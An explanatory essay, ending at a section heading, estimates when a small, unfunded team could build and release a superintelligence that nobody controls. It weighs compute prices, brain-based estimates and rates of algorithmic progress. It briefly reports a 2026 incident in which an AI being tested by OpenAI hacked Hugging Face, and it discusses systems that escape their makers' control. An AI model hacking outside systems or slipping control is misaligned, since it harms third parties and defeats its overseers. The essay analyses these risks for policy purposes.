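# How long would a small team need to build and release a rogue superintelligence?

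## What is being claimed, and what would a small team have to do?

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and large companies now pursue something similar in data centres that draw as much power as a city. How close they are is disputed. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates 1 to 10 years, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems are nowhere near matching general human capabilities.

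Most of the worry about superintelligence concerns those companies and the governments behind them. Some writers on AI risk look further ahead, to small teams without a giant data centre or state backing. They think such a team will one day be able to build a superintelligence and release it with nobody in control, though not for a good while.

### Two propositions

That view makes two claims. "Eventually" means that a small team will one day be able to build and release a superintelligence that nobody controls. "Not soon" means that this day is far off, usually decades away.

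People can accept either part without the other, but they can't consistently reject both, because something that never happens doesn't happen soon. Somebody who expects a cheap new kind of AI within ten years accepts "eventually" and rejects "not soon". Somebody who thinks that chips will hit physical limits first, or that governments will prevent it permanently, rejects "eventually" and so must accept "not soon".

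"Eventually" is also a very safe claim. It has no deadline, so nothing anyone observes next year could refute it. Nearly all the practical importance lies in "not soon", because a government with thirty years to prepare can make plans that would be impossible in three.

### Where the claim comes from

Scott Alexander makes the claim clearly in *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that defends a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. He wants the slowdown but doubts that it can last indefinitely, partly because chips and algorithms improve every year. An AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later need only "academic-grade hardware". The two governments could then no longer check each other's compliance, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Cheap measures could slow the trend, but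 he thinks stopping it altogether could take authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general economic slowdown, and he would rather have the job done "before a few decades are up".

Alexander is discussing whether states can verify an agreement, not what a small team could do. He writes of "a dangerous AI", which need not be a superintelligence, and a few scattered supercomputers could well cost more than a small team has. He also gives no calculation for his figure of a few decades. It is best read as an informed guess by somebody close to the forecasters (he did some of the writing for their plan, but speaks only for himself), and the small-team claim as an extension of his reasoning.

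An academic paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), made the same point two years earlier. It argues that because the cost of training a system to a given level of performance is falling, rules aimed at developers would have to cover more and more small actors, "someday potentially including individual citizens". It gives no date for this. Unlike Alexander, it concludes that society should prepare to absorb the effects, since controlling every developer would be both impractical and undesirable.

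An even older source is a quip by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. He called it Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years: every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Readers of the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) were arguing over the line by October 2015. It shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody can measure the IQ in question and a would-be builder of AI is held back mostly by a lack of equipment. But it contains both halves of the claim, since at that rate the required IQ would take 75 years to fall from 150 to 100. Alexander and Bernardi and colleagues later used chips and training costs to describe the same idea of a threshold that falls each year until somebody careless or malicious can cross it.

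Yudkowsky is also the best-known advocate of a nearly opposite picture. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether one project could improve its own AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the typical scenario of those years, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little computing power. The small team gets there first in that scenario, whereas in Alexander's it arrives long after the big players, when the price has dropped. A person can believe in dangerous small teams for either reason, and evidence against one does little to weaken the other. The claim seems to have no single originator, since people have arrived at it in such different ways.

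### Small, rogue, released

Here, a "small team" means up to a few dozen people with roughly $1 million to $100 million and no state backing. This is a working definition, not an established one, and it is broad, since the richest such team can buy a hundred times as much as the poorest.

A rogue system is one that acts outside anyone's effective control, whether or not its makers intended that. A team releases a system if it deliberately sets it loose, publishes the means to run it, or loses control of one it meant to keep. A superintelligence that stayed obedient to its makers would also be alarming, because it would give a few people enormous power, but that is a separate danger.

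How much more a team must do to release a rogue superintelligence after building it depends on how hard such systems are to control. Byrnes describes, and largely accepts, a scenario in which a superintelligence has no intrinsic interest in human survival unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first. If that is right, building one is enough, and an overconfident team could do it without meaning any harm. Experience with weaker systems gives this some support. CBS News points to the 2026 incident in which an AI that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has far more money and staff than any small team, and the system was well short of superintelligence. This doesn't prove that control is impossible, but it makes an accidental release by amateurs easy to believe.

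### How developers train a model, and what it takes to run one

A modern AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with its own stored numbers, called weights, and outputs a prediction, typically of the next token (a word or part of one). The weights determine whether its predictions are useful.

Training is the search for good weights. Developers start with random weights. They feed in text, compare the model's prediction with the token that came next, calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. They repeat this across trillions of tokens. Usually, they then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems or giving useful answers.

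By a standard rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text needs about 6*ND* operations. This total is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model with a hundred billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per weight for each token it handles, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for this model.

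Divide the training figure by the running figure and *N* drops out: training takes as much arithmetic as running the model for 3*D* tokens. In the example that is thirty trillion tokens, something like three hundred million books. So hardware that is hopelessly short of what training needs may still run the finished model comfortably, provided it has enough memory to hold the weights. (The rule flatters both sides a little. It leaves out the later rounds of training, and models that reason at length before they answer get through a great many tokens.)

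It also leaves out experiment compute, the computing power that developers use to try out ideas before the final training run. A team can skip much of this experimentation only if it has a proven recipe to copy.

Training a model produces a file containing its weights. Copying this file costs almost nothing compared with training, and anyone who has it can run and modify the model. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone may download these "open-weight" models. Others keep theirs private, though Bernardi and colleagues warn that these weights can be leaked or stolen.

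Two separate trends make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that gets the same ability from less training compute. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. The relation between them is simple:

cost of an ability = training compute it needs ÷ operations per dollar

If better methods halve the computing needed and better chips double the computing each dollar buys, the cost falls to a quarter. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. This is rapid diffusion, but Mosaic's figure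 is the company's own claim, and it is about matching an ability that somebody else had already reached. The original $4.6 million also fits inside a small team's budget as defined above, but it leaves out the researchers and the earlier experiments, and OpenAI was not a small team.

It is also unclear how much algorithmic progress helps developers with little compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, asks whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones or need a lot of compute to work. Epoch AI raises this question about AI systems that improve themselves, which a shortage of compute might hold back, but it matters just as much for small teams. If the biggest gains appear only in very large training runs, then a rate of progress measured at the frontier (the most capable systems of the day and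 the companies that build them) will overstate how quickly AI development gets cheaper for everybody else.

### Three routes

A small team could train a system from scratch with known methods, which is the route Alexander has in mind. In effect, the team waits for the price of the necessary computing power to fall. This works only if methods that lead to superintelligence exist and are available to outsiders. If the frontier companies find such methods and keep them secret, the team must rediscover them and pay for experiments as well as the final training run.

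The team could instead start from an existing model. Somebody else would then have paid for most of the training, and the team would pay to run the system and for any further training it needs. This route depends mainly on whether a company publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model and, if it doesn't, how well it protects them. A published or leaked model may still be far from superintelligence, in which case it gives the team a head start of unknown value. A team that merely ran a leaked superintelligence would not have built it in the ordinary sense, but the consequences for the rest of the world would be much the same.

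The remaining option is to discover a far more efficient kind of AI. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of the right design could be trained on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card. Money would then hardly matter, and he thinks tens of thousands of actors could use the method once it was known and developed. How long this route would take depends on when somebody has the idea, which trends in chip prices do little to predict.

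A team might well combine these routes, for instance by using an existing model to help look for a better method. They are still worth separating, because a measure that blocks one can fail to block another. Tight security at the frontier companies does not stop a team from developing a new idea, and tracking every large data centre does little to stop it from using a model that fits on a few machines.

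### Two clocks and two worlds

"How long?" can mean the calendar year in which a small team could do this, or the lag between the first system with a given ability and the point when a small team could build or run one like it. The answer also depends on whether the frontier keeps advancing freely or governments restrict it.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily these get mixed up. Suppose a dangerous ability needs a million times more computing power than a small team can afford today, and a frontier company can afford ten thousand times more than the small team. Suppose also that the cost of the ability falls tenfold every four years while both budgets stay fixed. The company is short by a factor of a hundred, so it gets there after two tenfold drops, or 8 years. The small team needs six drops, or 24 years. Now suppose instead that governments forbid companies to build the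 ability, and that the ban also slows research so that each tenfold drop takes 8 years.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| When could anyone build it, with no restrictions? | in 8 years |
| How far behind would a small team be? | 16 years |
| When could a small team build it, with no restrictions? | in 24 years |
| When could a small team build it, under the ban? | in 48 years |

These four answers share every assumption, even though they seem to conflict sharply. If everyone else obeys the ban, there is also no lag, because no one is ahead of the small team.

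The date and the lag also depend on different things. In the example, the lag is four years for each tenfold step between the two budgets, however difficult the ability is. Someone with no idea how much computing a superintelligence takes can therefore still hold a sensible view of the lag, at least on the known-methods route. A one-off gain that everybody shares changes the date but not the lag. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes the point that progress in hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. If chips became ten times cheaper overnight, the company and the small team in the example would both arrive four years earlier, still 16 years apart. Real frontier budgets have changed over time, and when they grow, the company arrives sooner and the lag gets longer.

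The published figures also measure different things, so they could all be true. The AI Futures Project's 1 to 10 years is an estimate for whoever gets there first, which in practice means a frontier developer. The few decades in Astral Codex Ten apply to a small actor in a world under restriction. One reader's reply to *Foom & Doom 1* describes a lag between the two kinds of developer. The reader expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

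Byrnes's own guess of "probably 5–25 years" is, like the AI Futures Project's, a forecast of when anyone will build superintelligence, and the two ranges overlap. But he doesn't believe that today's kind of model will ever get there, and he expects the kind that does to need so little computing that a small team would hardly be behind at all. Sorting the forecasts by clock and world doesn't resolve this disagreement.

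## How much computing power would it take, and how much can a small team get?

It is fairly easy to work out how much computing power a given budget buys, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. Relevant published estimates range from an amount a small team could rent today to far more than all the world's chips could supply. The largest training runs so far give a point of reference between those extremes, since none has produced a superintelligence.

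### The largest known training run

As of September 2025, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eighty times as much as the hundred-billion-weight model in the earlier example. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 (plausibly fourfold to sixfold).

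If that growth has continued, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by autumn 2026. This is an extrapolation, and developers seldom publish the numbers needed to check it. The figure for Grok 4 is more reliable, but the gap between a small team and the frontier is probably several times wider than the gap between a small team and Grok 4.

### What a small team can buy

Many companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and the usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100. At full speed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so developers multiply by a utilisation rate, the share of the theoretical maximum that they actually get:

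training compute = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × operations per second × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2 an hour, a common assumption until recently, $10 million would rent five million H100-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly one-seventieth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Chips now cost more than that. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026, $2.74 on an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The difference doesn't mean much because the prices come from different data. At the lower price, the range of small-team budgets works out as follows.

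| Budget | H100-hours | Training compute | How many times more Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 365,000 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 950 |
| $10 million | 3.6 million | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 95 |
| $100 million | 36 million | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 |

Even these figures are probably too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a chip similar to the H100 but with slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume even lower utilisation for the later stage, in which a model learns by trying to solve problems, because it spends most of that stage generating answers. At 25% utilisation, every amount of compute in the table would be more than a third lower.

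Still, the richest small team's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is several times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2023, which was on the order of 10²⁵. At least for the final run, a wealthy individual could now pay for computing on a scale that only a few companies could afford three years ago.

Besides money, the team needs all its chips at the same time and in the same place. To spend $100 million in three months, it would have to rent about 17,000 H100s at once. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100s for the same three months and cost about $950 million. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly puts the number of chips behind a cutting-edge AI at more than 100,000.

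Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But other customers want the rest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found in *The Great GPU Shortage* that on-demand capacity for every type of AI chip had sold out in early 2026.

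A team could buy chips instead of renting them. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000 in mid-2025, whereas renting one continuously for three years at $2.74 an hour costs $72,000. Over three years, a buyer therefore gets more than twice as much computation per dollar, before paying for electricity, cooling, networking and a building. But buying is slower, because $10 million gets the team 333 chips, which need three years to produce about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and frontier AI models will have advanced by then.

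### Could computing power become much dearer?

Renting an H100 has become more expensive over the past year, even though the chip went on sale in 2022 and ought to be losing value by now. The argument that small teams will catch up assumes the opposite, that computing power keeps getting cheaper. SemiAnalysis recorded a rise in one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a price of $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The October figure of $2.74 shows how much the market swings.

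The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, thinks chip rental prices will keep rising. If an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, then at current pay for engineers it should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is about fifteen times the rental price he was using and about ten times October's. He thinks supply can't grow fast enough to prevent this. He breaks the current threefold yearly growth in AI companies' compute into three factors: 1.4 times from better chips, 1.2 times from new factories, and 1.8 times from AI taking over production capacity that used to make chips for phones and other devices. The last and largest factor starts to run out around the end of 2027, when AI will already use most of the relevant capacity.

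Such a price rise would hurt small teams in particular. A frontier company could pay $20 an hour for a chip because its models would earn the money back, but a team with no revenue could not. At that price, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of what Grok 4 took, and the richest small team could buy only as much computing power as a $10 million team could when chips cost $2 an hour.

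Dwarkesh says he wrote the post in two hours, and he gives a good reason to doubt its argument. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Ehrlich lost because people found more metal and ways to use less of it. Dwarkesh suspects that chips are harder to replace than metals. Ten million artificial engineers might also each be worth much less than one human engineer is today, though he points out that economists usually reject this argument when people apply it to immigrants. He expects compute to become cheap again eventually, once robots can build chip factories. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* also predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive, but that efficiency gains will quickly bring today's frontier abilities to small, cheap models.

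Recent prices don't clearly support either side. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relays a report from late 2026 that SpaceX cut the rent on its newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 for smaller customers, which suggests a glut. But the price of the H200, the H100's successor, rose. Ornn had it at $4.56 an hour in early September, and Sen's article gives Ornn's price as $6.53. Smaller customers had also been paying SpaceX more than large ones. Google's deal, at roughly $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, comes to about $11 an hour per chip.

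The tenfold price rise would happen only once AI systems could replace skilled workers. It therefore mainly affects how far a small team would lag behind the first superintelligence, and is no reason to expect the first one later. It suggests that a small team trying to follow would face the highest prices for computing power just when it learned what to build.

### Pooling computers over the internet

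A team might hope to combine many machines that nobody rents out, such as university clusters and gaming computers, instead of paying for a data centre. But in ordinary training, thousands of chips share their proposed adjustments to the weights after every step, and a normal internet connection is far too slow for that. Researchers have partly solved this by letting each site train alone for a while between exchanges.

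Training a single model on machines in distant places works at a modest scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on several continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on a trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Grok 4. Later projects have trained models several times larger, but no publicly known project has come close to the frontier.

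Pooling also doesn't lower the cost of the computation. Someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity, and slow connections waste some of both. A small team gains most from pooling if thousands of other people donate their machines, but then the project is no longer small and would be hard to keep unnoticed. Pooling does weaken the assumption that a big training run must happen in one building.

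### The final training run is only part of the bill

All the figures so far cover only one successful training run, which can make them misleading. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took this as the price of building a frontier-class model.

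There's little reason to doubt the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2.8 million chip-hours can comfortably supply. But DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster, which would have cost around $60 million at the H100's price of $30,000 per chip.

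Denain and Wu have since measured how large the missing part tends to be, at least for computing. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, artificially generated training data, and models it never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu matched it to the models they had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

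These companies are the closest to a small team of any with published accounts, and each spent more on compute alone in a year than the richest small team has in total. If their ratios and OpenAI's apply, a team whose final run costs $10 million would spend between $44 million and $104 million on compute overall. In that case, the table of budgets above overstates what a team can spend on its final run by a factor of four to ten.

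A team with a proven recipe to copy should be able to put a larger share into final runs than this, but Denain and Wu found only weak signs of that effect. MiniMax, which trails the frontier, puts a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to learn from. But MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and without that family it drops to about 12%. Z.ai also trails the frontier, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show how much copying saves. The comparison may also understate the share a small team could reach, since all three companies develop several products at once and fund research that will only produce results later.

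The team would also have to pay for staff, data and training environments. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a broken program, with an automatic check of the result. Models learn by trial and error in these environments, which someone has to build in large numbers. If Anyone Builds It guesses that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve frontier AI methods, though it says a broader count could be far higher. Thirty ordinary software engineers would cost $7.5 million a year at the $250,000 each in Dwarkesh's example, and leading AI researchers earn much more. Salaries could easily use up most of a $10 million budget before the team rented any chips.

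### How much would it take to run a human-level mind?

None of this establishes how much computing power a superintelligence needs. No one has built one, so researchers have looked for something comparable. The obvious candidate is the human brain, because it is a physical object with general intelligence and researchers can try to estimate how much computing it does.

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. One of his methods counts the signals that cross the connections between the brain's neurons, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ each second. He allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. After comparing this with other methods, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software,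 and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for a contest that the same foundation ran, estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is at least a hundred thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, partly because Carlsmith asked a different question: how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. A computer may not need to imitate all of a brain cell's chemistry to think as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this possibility, and give only an 80% chance that the computing needed for human-level AI is within a factor of ten thousand of their estimate in either direction. That range begins at 10¹⁶, close to Carlsmith's figure.

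Whether a small team can afford the computing power depends on which of the two figures is right. At 40% utilisation, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ takes two or three H100s and costs about $7 an hour at October's price. The higher estimate takes between 250,000 and 2.5 million H100s and costs between $0.7 million and $7 million an hour, and even the richest small team would run out of money within a week. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that a human-level system, if somebody has invented one, will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043. If Carlsmith's figure is right, the chips already cost less than that, and only the software has yet to be invented.

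Current models offer some evidence for the lower end. A model that uses a hundred billion weights for each token and writes fifty tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second, and models of roughly this kind already write software and answer expert questions. So a good deal of skilled mental work doesn't seem to need 10²⁰ FLOP per second. But these models still fail at things that people find easy, and the abilities they lack might need much more computing power.

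### How much would it take to train one?

Brain estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a mind. To estimate what training would take, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy in 2020, compared the training of an AI with several biological processes that she called anchors. The smallest is a human childhood, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about thirty years. The largest is evolution, which comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP if producing a mind requires repeating everything our ancestors' nervous systems ever computed. For the anchors in between, she treated the brain as a neural network of a certain size and estimated how much data today's methods would need to train it.

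A small team can afford the childhood anchor, for about $2 million. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computing, and the result was not a superintelligence. So either 10¹⁵ is too low for the brain, or an AI trained with present methods learns far less than a child does from the same amount of arithmetic. A child also starts with whatever evolution has put into the genome, which the anchor doesn't count. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can learn little from the whole approach, because the computing an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, and a machine needn't use about as much as a brain does. This is a fair objection to treating any anchor as a forecast, but a weaker one to using the anchors only to show how wide the range of possibilities is.

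Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, avoids biology and starts from the measured behaviour of language models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had fitted a formula to a language model's average error in predicting the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* and *D* again stand for weights and training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. When they are small enough, even a careful judge needs to read a long passage before noticing that a machine wrote it. Epoch AI asks how much compute it would take to produce a model whose writing an expert judge could recognize only after reading a passage about as long as a scientific paper. It reasons that an AI whose scientific papers pass for real ones can probably do science.

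Epoch AI puts the length of the passage at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. It assumes that people need about 53 times as much text as a mathematically perfect judge to notice differences, so the perfect judge would need only about 400 tokens. That corresponds to an avoidable error of about 1/400 per token. According to the formula, the smallest training run that gets the error this low takes about 10³⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI treats such results as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less computing power than imitating text ever more exactly. It therefore moves its estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings 10³⁶ down to about 10³³.

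Neither number is reliable. Epoch AI works with wide distributions rather than single values, and it calls the factor of 53 perhaps its most subjective assumption. The exponents matter even more. If both are higher by 0.05, which is one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model, the unadjusted answer falls from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹. All these figures assume 2023 training methods, and better methods would lower them.

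| Estimate | What it covers | Computing power | Cost at $2.74 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | running a human-level system | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | $7 an hour |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | running a human-level system | 10²⁰–10²¹ FLOP per second | $0.7–7 million an hour |
| Cotra, childhood | training | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million |
| Grok 4, for comparison | training | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $950 million |
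| Direct Approach, adjusted | training | about 10³³ FLOP | about 16 times the world's yearly output |
| Cotra, evolution | training | 10⁴¹ FLOP | beyond any budget |

The training estimates differ so much because they assume different ways of acquiring intelligence. The childhood anchor assumes that engineers can match the learning ability of a newborn brain. The evolution anchor assumes that they know nothing and have to search blindly. The Direct Approach assumes that they keep using the methods of 2023 and make up for every weakness with more scale. Anyone who believes that a small team could build a superintelligence soon is betting that the computing power needed is near the bottom of the range, and there is no evidence yet that anyone knows how to do it with so little.

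All of them also concern human-level or economically transformative AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Superintelligence might take a larger training run, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much larger. Or it might take only many copies of a human-level system working together at high speed, in which case the cost of running them matters more than the cost of training. $100 million would run more than 1,600 copies for a year on Carlsmith's figure, but a single copy for less than a week on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

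## How fast is the computing power needed for a given ability falling?

Repeating Grok 4's training run would cost about $950 million today. A team that only wanted Grok 4's abilities could spend less, thanks to algorithmic progress since 2025. On most estimates, such progress cuts costs much faster than cheaper chips do, but its speed is very uncertain. Rates that fit at least one of the measurements range from about 20% a year to sixtyfold a year.

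### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed test score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. If the price-performance of chips had doubled every two years, the cost of a fixed amount of compute would have fallen by a factor of 11 over the same period.

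The estimated rate depends heavily on which score researchers choose to match. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that choosing an easier or harder target score could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Easy targets make progress look slow because early models can reach them just by using more compute.

Hernandez and Brown also warned that their figure leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Much older methods would have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match it, if they could have matched it at all. The published rates describe how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has shown that the ability is possible, and they are a poor guide to progress before then. Nobody has yet shown that superintelligence is possible, just as nobody had shown that AlexNet's performance was possible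 before 2012.

For language models, the best-known estimate is that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a formula like the one behind the Direct Approach, but treats each passing year as if it made every model and its training text bigger by fixed percentages, chosen to fit the data best. It estimates that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

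This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But some have better methods than others, and if those developers also have the most compute, it is hard to tell from the data whether methods or compute made their models better. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could greatly bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, concedes that this may be a devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

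Other sources give similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares Ho's rate with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using AI models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's number is only a guess and the price of using a finished model doesn't have to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one.

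A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then split the score into a part that comes from compute and a part that comes from everything else:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating *k* required sets of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three sets had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

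The weakest part of the estimate is *k*. Estimating it from the Llama 2 models alone gives a rate of fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The paper's full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Following the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones raised the central rate to ninefold.

### Catching up is faster than leading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks the usual threefold rate is far too low for a developer who is following somebody else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) rates the abilities of models from 2023 to 2025 by an index of ten common tests. For each level of the index, Aaron Scher, the paper's author, fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The line for the median level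 fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average across the levels, weighted by his own judgement of how much each line should count, gave a factor of about 60 a year.

A follower has the advantage of knowing that the ability is achievable, and it may be able to read how the leader did it. It can also train its own model on text written by a stronger model, or train it to imitate that model's predictions directly, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, which someone else had already trained.

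The catch-up rate is therefore the right one to use for a small team that follows the frontier, provided that the team can learn from the frontier's models. We can't infer much from it about how soon the frontier itself will reach superintelligence. It also doesn't apply if governments have banned the leading work, because the team would have nobody to copy.

The figures of 16 and 60 are uncertain. The lines for individual levels of ability give rates from 2 to 30,000 times a year, because most rest on a handful of models, and one inefficient model can distort them badly. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 with a great deal of compute, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well and had taken roughly a fifth as much. A fivefold drop every month would be a drop of about 240 million times a year.

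A commenter on the full version of the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* essay suspected that two such models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed them and got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 60, and the commenter accepted that the suspicion was wrong. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a roughly fortyfold fall in compute per year.

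Other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into the training data, so newer models look better than they are. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute needed for each use. Even so, the commenter's own forecast for the following year implied a drop of about 13 times, fairly close to Scher's 20 times. Scher gave an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Ho reviewed all these studies for Epoch AI and estimated a tenfold drop each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but warned that he might give a different answer on another day.

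### Do small training runs benefit as much?

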